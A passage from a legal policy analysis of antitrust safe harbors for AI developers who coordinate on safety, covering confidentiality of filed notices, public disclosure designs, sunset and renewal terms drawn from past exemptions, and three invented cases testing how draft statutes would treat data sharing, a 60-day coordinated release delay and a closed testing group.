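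Congress has a good claim to see the notices, because the Freedom of Information Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. But a separate rule limits how the notices may be used and has no exception for Congress, so the Department could argue that oversight is not one of the permitted purposes.

Confidentiality would make it hardest for an injured customer to challenge an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. If a customer knew only that two companies had released their models late, a court would probably dismiss the case before the customer saw any of the companies' documents. The best evidence of an agreement would be in the Department's files, and the Department could not release it.

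If the customer had other evidence and the case continued, the companies would have to produce the notice themselves to prove that they had filed one, as the exemption requires. Read literally, the limit on use might prevent even the companies from using the notice. A court would probably apply the limit only to the government, but the bill should say so.

The deadline for suing could also pass while the agreement is still secret. A plaintiff generally has four years to bring a federal antitrust claim for damages. Courts can extend this period if the defendants fraudulently concealed their conduct, but the developers could reply that they reported the agreement and that Congress ordered the government to keep it secret. The statute could start the four years on the day the agreement becomes public.

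The limit on use could also protect dishonest companies. If a notice revealed a price-fixing scheme, the Department could seek an injunction but arguably could not use the notice to prosecute anyone. It might not even be able to prosecute a company for lying in the notice.

The federal law on merger filings has better wording. It exempts the filings from the Freedom of Information Act but allows disclosure to Congress and in administrative and court proceedings. An AI statute could copy those exceptions and also give the FTC and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access.

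### Two systems that publish

The joint research act's notices give only names and a general subject. For example, MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, reported changes to its membership on 26 February 2025, and the notice appeared in the *Federal Register* 20 days later. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Group Adds and Drops Members to Maintain Antitrust Shield* (2025), the notice listed five new members and three departures and noted that membership remained open. A competitor could learn from this whom to contact and that it could apply to join, but nothing about any member's next model.

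Publishing the members' names and the general subject is enough for a research group, because its members can still compete in selling their products. A coordinated delay requires fuller disclosure because the harm to customers depends on what the companies have agreed to withhold and for how long.

Australia's competition regulator keeps a public register of applications for authorization, with the supporting documents and the submissions of people who object. Applicants can ask it to leave out confidential material. The regulator must exclude certain items, such as secret formulas and current production costs, and may exclude others if it accepts that they are confidential. If it refuses a request, the applicant can withdraw the material.

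The Australian system publishes by default and makes companies justify each omission, which is a good rule for commercial secrets. But an official should also be able to remove dangerous information that applicants have not asked to omit, because companies may be careless about details that threaten the public but not their own sales.

### Partial disclosure

The most useful compromise is a public summary with a confidential annex. The summary would disclose the agreement's existence and main terms, and the annex would contain the evidence of danger. Companies would be tempted to put anything embarrassing in the annex, so someone else should check what they withhold. The Center could decide what is too dangerous to publish, and the Antitrust Division could decide what is a genuine trade secret.

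A second design is to publish the information after a fixed period. This approach has been tested in software security, where many researchers who find a flaw tell the company privately and set a date for publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. The deadline gives the company time to fix the flaw but prevents it from waiting indefinitely.

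Evidence suggests that disclosure changes companies' behavior. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in a 2010 study that a software company was roughly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. A publication deadline might similarly encourage AI developers to finish the safety work that justified their delay. But because some dangers have no fix, the deadline for an annex should require a review, after which only the parts that have become safe to disclose are published.

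Publishing the agreement itself after a fixed delay also works badly. If developers pause for three months and the notice appears after 90 days, customers learn of the pause when it is nearly over. They could still claim damages if the pause was unlawful, but a court could not restore the lost time.

To address a similar problem, Project Zero began in July 2025 to announce each flaw within about a week of reporting it, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. An AI statute could similarly require that the fact of a delay be published quickly and its technical basis later. A seven-day deadline for the first notice would match both this practice and the Shipping Act's rule for sending notices to the *Federal Register*.

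The remaining options keep individual agreements secret but let someone else check the government's work:

- Reports to congressional committees would let elected officials question the Antitrust Division about a particular delay. The House Judiciary Committee is a natural recipient because the House sent it H.R. 9914. Committee members can be partisan and can leak, so the most dangerous details should stay with the Center.
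- Yearly counts cost little. The antitrust agencies already publish them for merger filings, which number in the thousands in a typical year. With only two or three delays a year, however, a count would tell customers almost nothing, and in some years outsiders could guess the companies involved.
- An inspector general could read every notice and check whether the delays ended on time and whether the Division examined them. This would expose official neglect, but only afterward. The President can also remove an inspector general, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

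An injured customer would not learn from any of the three that it has a claim, so they are useful alongside a public summary but poor substitutes for one.

Other legislation may provide some of the missing information. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them and report safety incidents. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the act, also cosponsor H.R. 9914. Lau and colleagues report that by December, Trahan was revising the act to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that improves itself. An incident report would describe an accident but would not necessarily reveal that rivals had agreed to delay their models in response. The two bills could work together if a notice of delay had to cite any public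 incident report on the same danger.

### An outline for a public notice

Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." Felstead quotes this as advice on making a pause work, but customers and excluded developers need the same information to judge whether the pause is justified. This outline divides that information between a public notice and an annex.

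| Subject | Public notice | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Every company that has agreed | Which company's model prompted the agreement |
| Restriction | The activity the companies will limit and the general class of models | Names and capabilities of unreleased models |
| Dates | The start, the planned end and any extension | Each company's own release schedule |
| Danger | The relevant item on the statute's list, and whether a test or an accident revealed it | Test questions, results and the weakness itself |
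| End of the delay | The kind of evidence that will end it and who will judge that evidence | Detailed results and unfinished safety work |
| Verification | Who checks that the companies comply | Computing records and security arrangements |
| Outsiders | How developers can join and how customers can object | Security details of individual applicants |

For example, a notice might state that two named developers will not release new models above a specified capability level before 1 June because a test revealed a weapons risk. It might add that the Center will decide whether the problem is fixed. It would not specify whether the weapon was biological, chemical or digital. Leaving this out would give attackers less information but make the claim harder for outside researchers to test. The Center could later publish a more specific description if it found that the information was already widely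 known.

The end date of a delay should be public, despite the commercial risk that competitors will use it to plan their own releases. Without it, customers cannot estimate their losses or challenge an excessive delay. An extension should require a new notice with a new explanation.

In rare cases, even a vague notice could lead attackers to a flaw before the developers can fix it. The Center could then postpone publication for up to 30 days if it recorded its reasons. It should not do so merely because the flaw is serious. Project Zero shortens its usual deadline to seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps users from protecting themselves. For the same reason, developers that delay a model because criminals are already misusing an earlier version should not get a postponement.

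## Setting an expiry date and terms of renewal

Public notices would also help Congress judge, after a few years, whether a safe harbor for AI should continue. The U.S. Senate text of the 2026 bill has no expiry date, no required review, and no rule for agreements still running if Congress repeals it. A sunset clause would end the exemption on a set date unless its supporters won a new vote in Congress.

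The case for a sunset clause is strongest when a field changes quickly, because drafters have to guess which risks will matter. The 2026 bill, for example, protects coordinated delay, which was absent from the central provision of the Law Reform Institute's draft 14 months earlier. An expiry date, which the insurance and farm exemptions never had, limits the damage from a bad guess.

Congress may not renew the safe harbor before it expires, leaving companies unprotected. Each renewal also gives companies a chance to lobby for broader protection and legislators a chance to demand something unrelated. Developers may be reluctant to spend three years building a shared test laboratory if their legal protection could end in two.

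### Lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity act

The 2015 cybersecurity act had a ten-year term so that Congress could revisit and revise it, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). The dates below come from Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) and MeriTalk.

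| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended, and the act lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended the act to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The extension ended, and the act lapsed for a few days |
| 3 February 2026 | A new extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from 30 September 2025 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended the act to 11 December 2026 |

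In early December 2026, Congress had still not decided what would happen to the act after 11 December. The House's defense bill would extend it through 2035, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades. Congress also needed a new funding measure by then, which could include another short extension of the act. The funding measure depended mainly on a dispute over military operations against Iran.

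Nobody appears to have measured how much companies shared during the lapses. Computer Weekly wrote that the effect of the 2025 lapse "appears to have been limited". Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from sharing. Daniel wants Congress to renew the act, so his admission that he saw little change is more credible than a warning of disaster would have been.

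His remarks do not prove the antitrust exemption was useless. The first lapse lasted only six weeks, existing groups already had procedures, and the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats remained in force. Companies may also have expected Congress to restore their protection retroactively, as it did in February. A coordinated delay would be much harder to continue through a lapse, because customers have more reason to sue over a delayed product than over a technical warning.

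The stalemate over a longer renewal has little to do with antitrust. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not support one without an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His objection has prevailed even though his Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the act through fiscal 2035 and the House committee unanimously approved a similar bill.

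The extensions also did not produce the revision the sunset clause was meant to encourage. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February extension changed only the expiry date. Industry groups have asked for a ten-year renewal. "We can no longer keep doing minor extensions," said Tatyana Bolton, executive director of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, in a July statement quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Daniel suggested renewing the existing text for a medium term to give lawmakers time to update it for AI.

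### The college financial-aid exemption

For decades, a group of private colleges agreed on how to calculate what a student's family could pay. The Department of Justice sued nine of them in 1991, alleging price-fixing. Congress responded in 1992 with a temporary exemption, later called section 568, for colleges that admit students without considering their finances.

Congress renewed the exemption in 1994, 1997, 2001, 2008 and 2015, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2015* (2015). The original term was two years, and the renewals ran for three, four, seven, seven and seven years. The 2001 renewal came seven weeks late, on 20 November, but Congress backdated it to 30 September.

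That renewal also included an unusually good review clause. Congress' *Need-Based Educational Aid Act of 2001* (2001) required GAO to report by September 2006, two years before the next expiry date. It named the data GAO should examine, including the share of first-year students who received grants, the size of those grants and the amounts families paid. GAO also had to consider similar data from colleges outside the exemption, where useful, and participating colleges had to keep records on each student for the study.

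GAO's *Higher Education* (2006) found that 28 colleges had formed a group to use the exemption and that 25 of them had adopted the group's common method of assessing financial need. Families of admitted students were expected to pay an average of $27,166 at these colleges and $27,395 at comparable ones. GAO concluded that the common method had not significantly affected what students paid or how likely they were to enroll.

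GAO's study was careful but came early. The colleges adopted the method between 2002 and 2005, while the latest national student data in GAO's statistical model came from 2003–2004. Twelve of the 25 colleges had adopted the method only in part. GAO also warned that its work was not the kind of market analysis used in an antitrust investigation. Congress had not specifically asked it to check whether the colleges ignored applicants' finances, as the exemption required.

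The 2015 renewal received much less scrutiny. The House committee held no hearings, approved the bill by voice vote and relied on GAO's nine-year-old findings. It did let one permission expire, for exchanging students' financial data through a third party, because the colleges had not used it. Two years later, an association of private colleges proposed extending antitrust protection to all private nonprofit colleges, according to NAICU's *Anti-Trust*.

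In 2022, former students sued 17 universities, alleging that some members of the group had considered applicants' finances and that the common method had raised the price of attendance. That August, the judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the exemption applied only if all the participating universities met the admissions condition, as BakerHostetler's *Federal Court Decision a Reminder Antitrust Laws Apply to Higher Education* explains. Congress let the exemption expire on 30 September. The students' lawyers called this confirmation that the universities had abused it, according to Times Higher Education's *Aid-setting exemption ends for top US universities* (2022), but Congress's failure to renew the exemption is weak evidence of its reasons.

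Twelve universities have settled for a total of about $319 million, Cities 92.9 reports. Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania are still contesting the case. In January 2026, the judge left the question of whether the exemption protected them for trial, according to LCW's *Court Allows Claims Challenging Universities' Coordinated Financial Aid Methodology to Move Forward* (2026). He later allowed the students to sue as a class, and the universities have appealed. If they lose the appeal, they could face a class of more than 200,000 members and at least $1.7 billion in damages, according to Yona's *Five Remaining Elite Universities Granted Appeal of Class Certification* (2026).

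In Bloomberg Government's *Higher Ed Sector Must Adapt as Antitrust Scrutiny Intensifies*, a lawyer for the University of Pennsylvania called the exemption "somewhat illusory" because practices it permitted had led to years of litigation. He represents a defendant, and the students dispute that the universities met the exemption's conditions. But developers would face a similar risk under an AI statute if one member's undisclosed breach could end the whole group's protection.

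The expiry date let Congress end the exemption without passing a repeal. However, it was a private lawsuit that brought the alleged breach to light, not any of the five renewals. A review of an AI safe harbor should therefore examine whether companies met its conditions as well as what happened to prices.

### The year-2000 law and European shipping

Congress could choose an expiry date more easily when it passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998. Many computers stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. The act exempted companies from antitrust law when they worked together solely to prevent or fix such failures. The exemption ended on 14 July 2001, about 18 months after the rollover to 2000, when companies had little left to coordinate. It did not cover boycotts, market allocation or agreements on prices or output, so a similar law for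 AI would probably not protect a coordinated delay.

The European Union's exemption for shipping consortia is a better example of how a review can change the outcome. The European Commission introduced it in 1995 for carriers that ran joint services, and renewed it several times. The final version covered groups with no more than 30 percent of a market and did not allow price-fixing. In 2020, the Commission extended it for four years. Freight rates then rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, and cargo owners complained about poor service.

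The Commission began its next review in 2022 by asking carriers, their customers and port operators for evidence. It found that few consortia qualified, that the exemption saved carriers little in legal costs, and that it no longer helped small carriers compete with large ones. It let the exemption expire on 25 April 2024. Carriers can still cooperate, but they have to assess their agreements under ordinary competition law.

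Shipping companies kept cooperating after the exemption ended. The Gemini alliance began operating about nine months later, in February 2025. This suggests that companies will make long commitments without a special exemption if the project is profitable and probably legal anyway. An agreement to delay an AI model may be neither, so its parties would depend much more on the statute.

### A fixed date or a triggering event

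A fixed expiry date avoids disputes over whether the statute has ended. AI risks have no known date comparable to 1 January 2000 for the Y2K problem. If the statute ended when "advanced AI is safe" or when "the emergency is over", companies and their customers would disagree about whether that had happened.

A triggering event can still be useful for ending part of the exemption early. If Congress later requires developers to stop work on models that cross a specified danger threshold, the safe harbor statute could end protection for agreements about that danger on the day the requirement takes effect.

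Congress should also consider its own calendar when choosing the date. The 2015 act originally expired on the last day of the government's fiscal year, so its renewal became tied to disputes over funding. Funding bills helped the extensions get past Senator Paul's objection, but the act lapsed when those bills were late. An expiry date of 30 June in an odd-numbered year would avoid both the usual autumn funding deadline and the final months before a congressional election.

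### Review before renewal

GAO could report to Congress six months to a year before the exemption expires. For each coordinated delay, the statute should require it to examine:

- the planned and actual length of the delay, and when each model would otherwise have been ready
- the danger the companies reported, and whether they fixed it
- whether a developer outside the agreement released a similar model in the meantime
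- requests to join and the reasons for any refusal
- whether each company met the conditions of the exemption

Congress should also give GAO express access to the companies' notices, whose use the 2026 bill restricts, and require companies to keep the supporting records. One reason to keep those records for several years after the exemption ends is that the judge in the financial-aid litigation declined to limit claims to the previous four years because students were unlikely to notice the injury (Beecher Local, *Elite private colleges can't cap off price-fixing collusion class action*, 2026).

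### The burden at renewal

Developers should have to show why the exemption is still needed, since they have most of the evidence. The need is harder to show if nobody has used the exemption. Congress dropped the colleges' unused permission to exchange data, and it could also drop the exemption for a type of AI agreement that no company had tried. An unused delay provision is harder to judge, because there may have been no danger serious enough to justify a delay. Developers could then point to incidents in which they would have needed the provision.

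The burden of proof matters little if one committee chairman can prevent a vote on renewal. Congress could include in the statute a fast-track procedure, as it has for trade agreements, that guarantees each chamber a vote by a set date. Either chamber could later change its rules to avoid the vote, but the procedure would still make an accidental lapse less likely without making renewal automatic.

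### Protection for earlier acts

A savings clause keeps a law in force for things people did before it expired. The 2015 cybersecurity act has one, covering earlier actions and the information companies obtained through them. Section 568 has none, but the judge still treated the exemption as a possible defense for what the universities did before it expired. A general federal law preserves liabilities under expired temporary statutes but does not mention immunities, so an AI statute should include its own savings clause rather than leave the point to a court.

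A coordinated delay needs a further provision because it may still be under way when the statute expires. If developers begin a 90-day delay on 1 November and the statute lapses on 11 December, an ordinary savings clause would protect what they did before the 11th but might not protect their compliance afterward. They would then have to choose between abandoning the agreement and risking treble damages, even if the danger that prompted the delay remained.

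The clause could let a delay that the government has already approved continue until its recorded end date or 90 days after the statute expires, whichever comes first. It should not cover extensions or new restrictions. The 90-day limit would also keep developers from signing a two-year pause on the last day of the exemption.

Congress can also backdate a renewal, but companies cannot count on it doing so. A developer that stopped cooperating in October 2025 gained nothing from the retroactive protection Congress passed the following February.

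### Two, five or ten years

A ten-year term would give companies the most certainty, but the 2015 act shows how outdated definitions can become in that time. Congress passed it years before ordinary customers could use a large language model. Daniel told Roll Call that its definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but that the act would "absolutely" benefit from additions on subjects such as distillation. Ten years is far too long for an agreement to delay. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in cyber capabilities, so a danger found in one company's model could soon appear in models anyone can download.

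A five-year term suits information sharing and joint testing, which pose little risk to competition. It allows time to build a laboratory or a secure reporting system, and time for a serious review. GAO took 16 months to study the colleges, so under a two-year law it would have had to begin within eight months of enactment to report before the law expired.

Two years is a better term for coordinated delay, despite that difficulty. There would probably be only a few agreements, so GAO could read every notice without building a statistical model of thousands of students. A report due after 18 months would give Congress six months to act on it. If developers had made no agreements by then, Congress would have little new evidence, but it could renew the provision for another two years without committing itself to a permanent exemption.

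Frequent votes would still favor the largest companies, which can afford to lobby every time. Two years might also be too short for developers to build a system for verifying a pause, for example by monitoring computing power. The statute could reduce this problem by covering the system's design and testing under the five-year provision, so that only the agreement to pause depended on the two-year term.

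## Testing a draft statute on three cases

Drafting choices interact, so a statute can produce a bad result even when its definition and filing rule are each reasonable. This section applies current law, the 2026 bill and two hypothetical AI statutes to three invented cases. One hypothetical statute is modeled on the joint research act and the other on the export certificate program.

### The invented cases

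Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented developers with 40, 25 and 15 percent of the American market for advanced AI models.

In the first case, which is invented, an engineer at Alder notices several hundred accounts sending the kind of queries a distiller would use. That afternoon she sends an engineer at Birch the accounts' network addresses, the times of their queries, and hashed prompts, which are coded fingerprints that let Birch find matching queries without reading Alder's. The companies have no contract, and neither engineer knows who controls the accounts. Most turn out to belong to a private Chinese company. Alder and Birch separately decide to block the accounts, but one belongs to an honest software reseller, which loses $2 million and sues, claiming that the two developers agreed to boycott it.

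The second case is invented. On 1 March, a test shows that Alder's finished model can break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Birch has a similar model ready, and Cedar's needs a few more weeks of work. The three agree to withhold their models for 60 days, from 5 March until 4 May, while they build a safeguard. A cybersecurity company that had ordered Alder's model sues over a loss of $20 million, spread evenly over the 60 days.

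In the third case, which is invented, the same three developers sign a contract to write tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, and to share the tests only among themselves. Buyers begin asking every seller for its test results. Elm, a startup, asks to join the group, which refuses without giving a reason. Elm then loses a $5 million contract because it has no results to show.

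### The four regimes

The joint research act is part of current law, but the current-law rows below assume that the developers have filed no notice under it. The "research model" is an AI statute that copies the act's rules and exclusions, and its rows assume that the developers file whenever filing would help.

The certification statute takes its procedure from the export law in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It replaces that law's competition test, which an effective delay could hardly pass, with a requirement that applicants show their conduct is reasonably necessary to reduce a specified AI danger.

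Under the U.S. Code, an export certificate blocks ordinary antitrust suits over the conduct it describes, but injured people can still bring a narrower claim that the conduct fails the statutory test. They can obtain an injunction and recover their actual losses, though the court presumes that certified conduct passes. They must sue within two years of learning of the failure and within four years of when the claim arises. The Code also lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest".

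### Results

In the table, "anyone" means the Department of Justice, the FTC, state attorneys general and injured private parties. A dagger (†) marks an answer that depends on wording no court has interpreted, including the test invented for the certification statute. The awards cover only the plaintiff in each case and leave out interest and legal fees.

| Case and regime | Covered? | What to file, and when | Who can sue | Who must prove what | Largest award | Right result? |
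|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current law | No safe harbor, but the exchange is probably legal | Nothing | Anyone | Reseller: an agreement to block it, and harm to competition unless the per se rule applies | $6 million | Mostly |
| 1. 2026 bill | Yes† | Nothing | Anyone | Reseller: a violation. Developers: good faith and exclusive purpose | $0 if the defense succeeds†, otherwise $6 million | Yes |
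| 1. Research model | No, because there is no contract | Notice within 90 days of a written agreement | Anyone | Same as current law | $6 million | No |
| 1. Certification | Only if an earlier certificate describes such exchanges | Application at least a month ahead | Anyone, or injured persons and the Attorney General if certified | Same as current law. If certified, reseller: the exchange fails the test† | $6 million, or $2 million if certified | No |
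| 2. Current law | No | Nothing | Anyone | Customer: the agreement and its loss, plus harm to competition under the rule of reason | $60 million | No, if the danger is real |
| 2. 2026 bill | Yes† | Written notice before the delay begins | Anyone | Customer: a violation. Developers: good faith and exclusive purpose | $0 if the defense succeeds†, otherwise $60 million | Only if the whole delay was justified |
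| 2. Research model | No | A notice would not help | Anyone | Same as current law | $60 million | No |
| 2. Certification | Only the last 24 days, at best | Application on 1 March | Anyone for the first 36 days, then injured persons and the Attorney General | Customer: a violation at first, then that the delay fails the test† | $44 million | No, because protection comes too late |
| 3. Current law | Rule of reason for the testing contract | Nothing | Anyone | Elm: the refusal harmed competition as well as Elm | $15 million | Partly |
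| 3. 2026 bill | The sharing is, but perhaps not the refusal† | Nothing | Anyone | Elm: a violation. Developers: good faith and exclusive purpose | $0 if the defense covers the refusal†, otherwise $15 million | No |
| 3. Research model | Yes† | Notice within 90 days of signing | Anyone | Same as current law | $5 million | Partly |
| 3. Certification | Yes, once certified† | Application up to 90 days before sharing begins | Injured persons and the Attorney General | Elm: the refusal fails the test† | $5 million | Yes, if the certificate sets fair terms for joining |

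### Case one: account data

The reseller would have trouble proving an agreement under current law because Alder and Birch decided separately, though a message proposing that both block the account would help the reseller's claim. This case illustrates why Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions.

The 2026 bill improves on current law because the engineers can act the same day and later cite a statute. Its weak point is that it may not cover distillation by a private Chinese company. However, the permitted purposes in the U.S. Senate text include "identifying" and "investigating" a risk, so the engineers could argue that an honest suspicion was enough when they exchanged the data. If a court instead asked who controlled the accounts, the protection would depend on a fact neither engineer could have known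 at the time.

Alder could also keep its exemption while Birch lost its exemption for lack of internal controls, because the bill requires controls only of a company that receives information. But if Birch replied with a list of matching accounts, Alder would become a recipient too, so both companies need controls before their engineers start talking.

The research model does not protect a casual exchange. If the companies had signed a standing agreement and filed a notice, the largest award could fall to $2 million, but only if a court accepted that tracing suspicious accounts is the "systematic study" of observable facts or another activity listed in the U.S. joint research act. The act would still not cover an agreement to block the accounts, because that would restrict whom the companies serve.

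Certification is too slow for a new warning. The companies could get a general procedure certified in advance, but the certificate would protect only exchanges that matched its description.

### Case two: the 60-day delay

The customer has the same claim under current law and the research model, because the joint research act does not cover an agreement to withhold products. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification, "however compelling", would save an agreement that a court classified as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict output. A court might apply the rule of reason instead, but Alder's lawyers would have to plan for a $60 million claim from this customer alone. Felstead warns that other customers could then bring class actions.

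The 2026 bill could reduce the award to nothing, which is the right result if the developers needed all 60 days. Suppose instead that they finish the safeguard on 14 April, after 40 days, but keep their models off the market until 4 May. A sensible award would be the customer's loss over the last 20 days, about $6.7 million. But those days are one-third of the delay and would serve no safety purpose, and a court would probably consider that more than the "insubstantial part" the bill allows. The developers would then lose the exemption for all 60 days and owe $60 million. A sympathetic court might treat the last 20 days as a separate action, but the bill doesn't direct it to.

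Cedar is in the worst position. Its model was not ready when the delay began, so it might fail to prove its purpose even if Alder and Birch prove theirs. The bill does not specify whether there is still a violation when two of the three parties are exempt. If there is, Cedar alone could owe the entire $60 million.

Under the certification statute, the developers could not get a certificate in time to cover the whole delay. Suppose they apply on 1 March and the Secretary of Commerce publishes the notice on 10 March. The earliest a certificate could issue is 10 April, when 36 days of the delay have already passed. The customer lost $12 million in those days and could recover three times that amount. For the remaining 24 days, it could recover only its actual loss of $8 million, so the largest award would be $44 million. If the Secretary used the full 90 days, the decision would come on 30 May,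 almost four weeks after the delay ended.

The export law backdates approved amendments, which could solve this problem. If the three developers already held a certificate for joint safety work, they could request an amendment on 1 March, and approval in May would protect the whole delay. The largest award would then be $20 million. But the export law allows amendments that reflect a relevant "change", and officials might decide that a new agreement to withhold products needed a new application. An AI statute should specify whether an amendment can cover such an agreement.

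The certification statute would also make officials consider the developers' combined market share. Within seven days of receiving an export application, the Secretary must send the Attorney General any information the department has about the applicant's market share. The 2026 bill doesn't require information about market share, so the three developers would not have to disclose in their notice that they control 80 percent of the market.

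However, if the Secretary concluded that a certified delay no longer qualified, revocation could not take effect until at least 30 days after written notice. Revocation would therefore be nearly useless for a 60-day delay. The certificate itself should state that the delay ends when the safeguard passes a specified test.

### Case three: the closed testing group

Closed testing already happens, as in the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic. It becomes a competitive problem when buyers expect results that only a group's members can produce.

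Under current law, the testing contract would probably be judged under the rule of reason even without a notice. Elm would have to prove that its exclusion harmed competition in the market, which is harder than proving it lost a contract. The three developers' 80 percent share would help Elm's case, as would their failure to give a reason.

The 2026 bill could leave Elm worse off. The developers could use it to defend their exchange of tests, and because the bill requires no notice of such exchanges, Elm might never learn who belonged to the group. Elm's best argument is that the bill protects companies that "provide or exchange" information, and refusing to share does neither. Elm could add that the bill does not permit boycotts. The developers would reply that keeping dangerous tests within a small group is part of the internal controls the bill requires. Both readings are plausible, so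 the drafters should specify whether the bill protects a refusal to share.

The research model limits Elm's award to $5 million, which seems fair for a testing project that the developers have disclosed. But the joint research act expressly lets a venture operate on a "protected and proprietary basis", and the developers could cite this to justify keeping the tests to themselves. A refusal to share could still be unlawful, because the court would consider its effect on competition. And if the three promised not to share tests that each had written before the venture began, the act would not protect that promise unless it was reasonably required to prevent misappropriation.

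Certification gives Elm the best opportunity to object early. The notice in the *Federal Register* must name the applicants and describe their conduct. Officials can attach conditions to a certificate, such as written criteria for new members. If they issue one without such conditions, Elm has 30 days to challenge the decision in court. A startup founded two months later would miss that deadline and could only claim that the group's conduct fails the statutory test.

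Elm would take a serious financial risk by bringing that claim. If the court finds that the certified conduct meets the test, the plaintiff must pay the defendants' legal costs, even if the suit was reasonable. Three large developers could easily spend more than $5 million on their defense, so Elm might not dare to sue. An AI certification statute should use the joint research act's milder rule, which makes plaintiffs pay defendants' costs only if their claims were frivolous or similarly improper.

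### Ten questions for judging a draft

None of the four regimes gives a good result in all three cases. A reader can put these questions to any draft:

1. Can an engineer use the protection on the day she finds a problem? The research model failed in case one because there was no contract, and certification failed because it took at least a month.
2. Does the protection survive an honest mistake about who is behind a threat? The 2026 bill might not protect the engineers if the distiller was a private company.
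3. Do companies know which controls they need before they communicate? Birch could lose its exemption over a message that it had not asked for.
4. Does protection begin when the danger does? In case two, a certificate came too late for the first 36 days.
5. Is there any result between a full exemption and treble damages? The bill offered the developers either $0 or $60 million.
6. If only part of a delay was unjustified, do the companies pay only for that part? Under the bill, 20 unnecessary days could cost them their protection for all 60.
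7. What happens to the other members if one has a bad motive, and how much does that member owe? The bill leaves both points open for Cedar.
8. Must anyone consider the companies' combined market share? A notice under the bill could omit the fact that the parties to the delay held 80 percent.
9. Does the draft say when a group may refuse a new member? The bill and the research model both left Elm to argue over words written for a different purpose.
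10. Can an excluded company learn about the group in time, and afford to challenge it? The bill required no notice of the testing group, and the certification statute could make Elm pay its rivals' lawyers.
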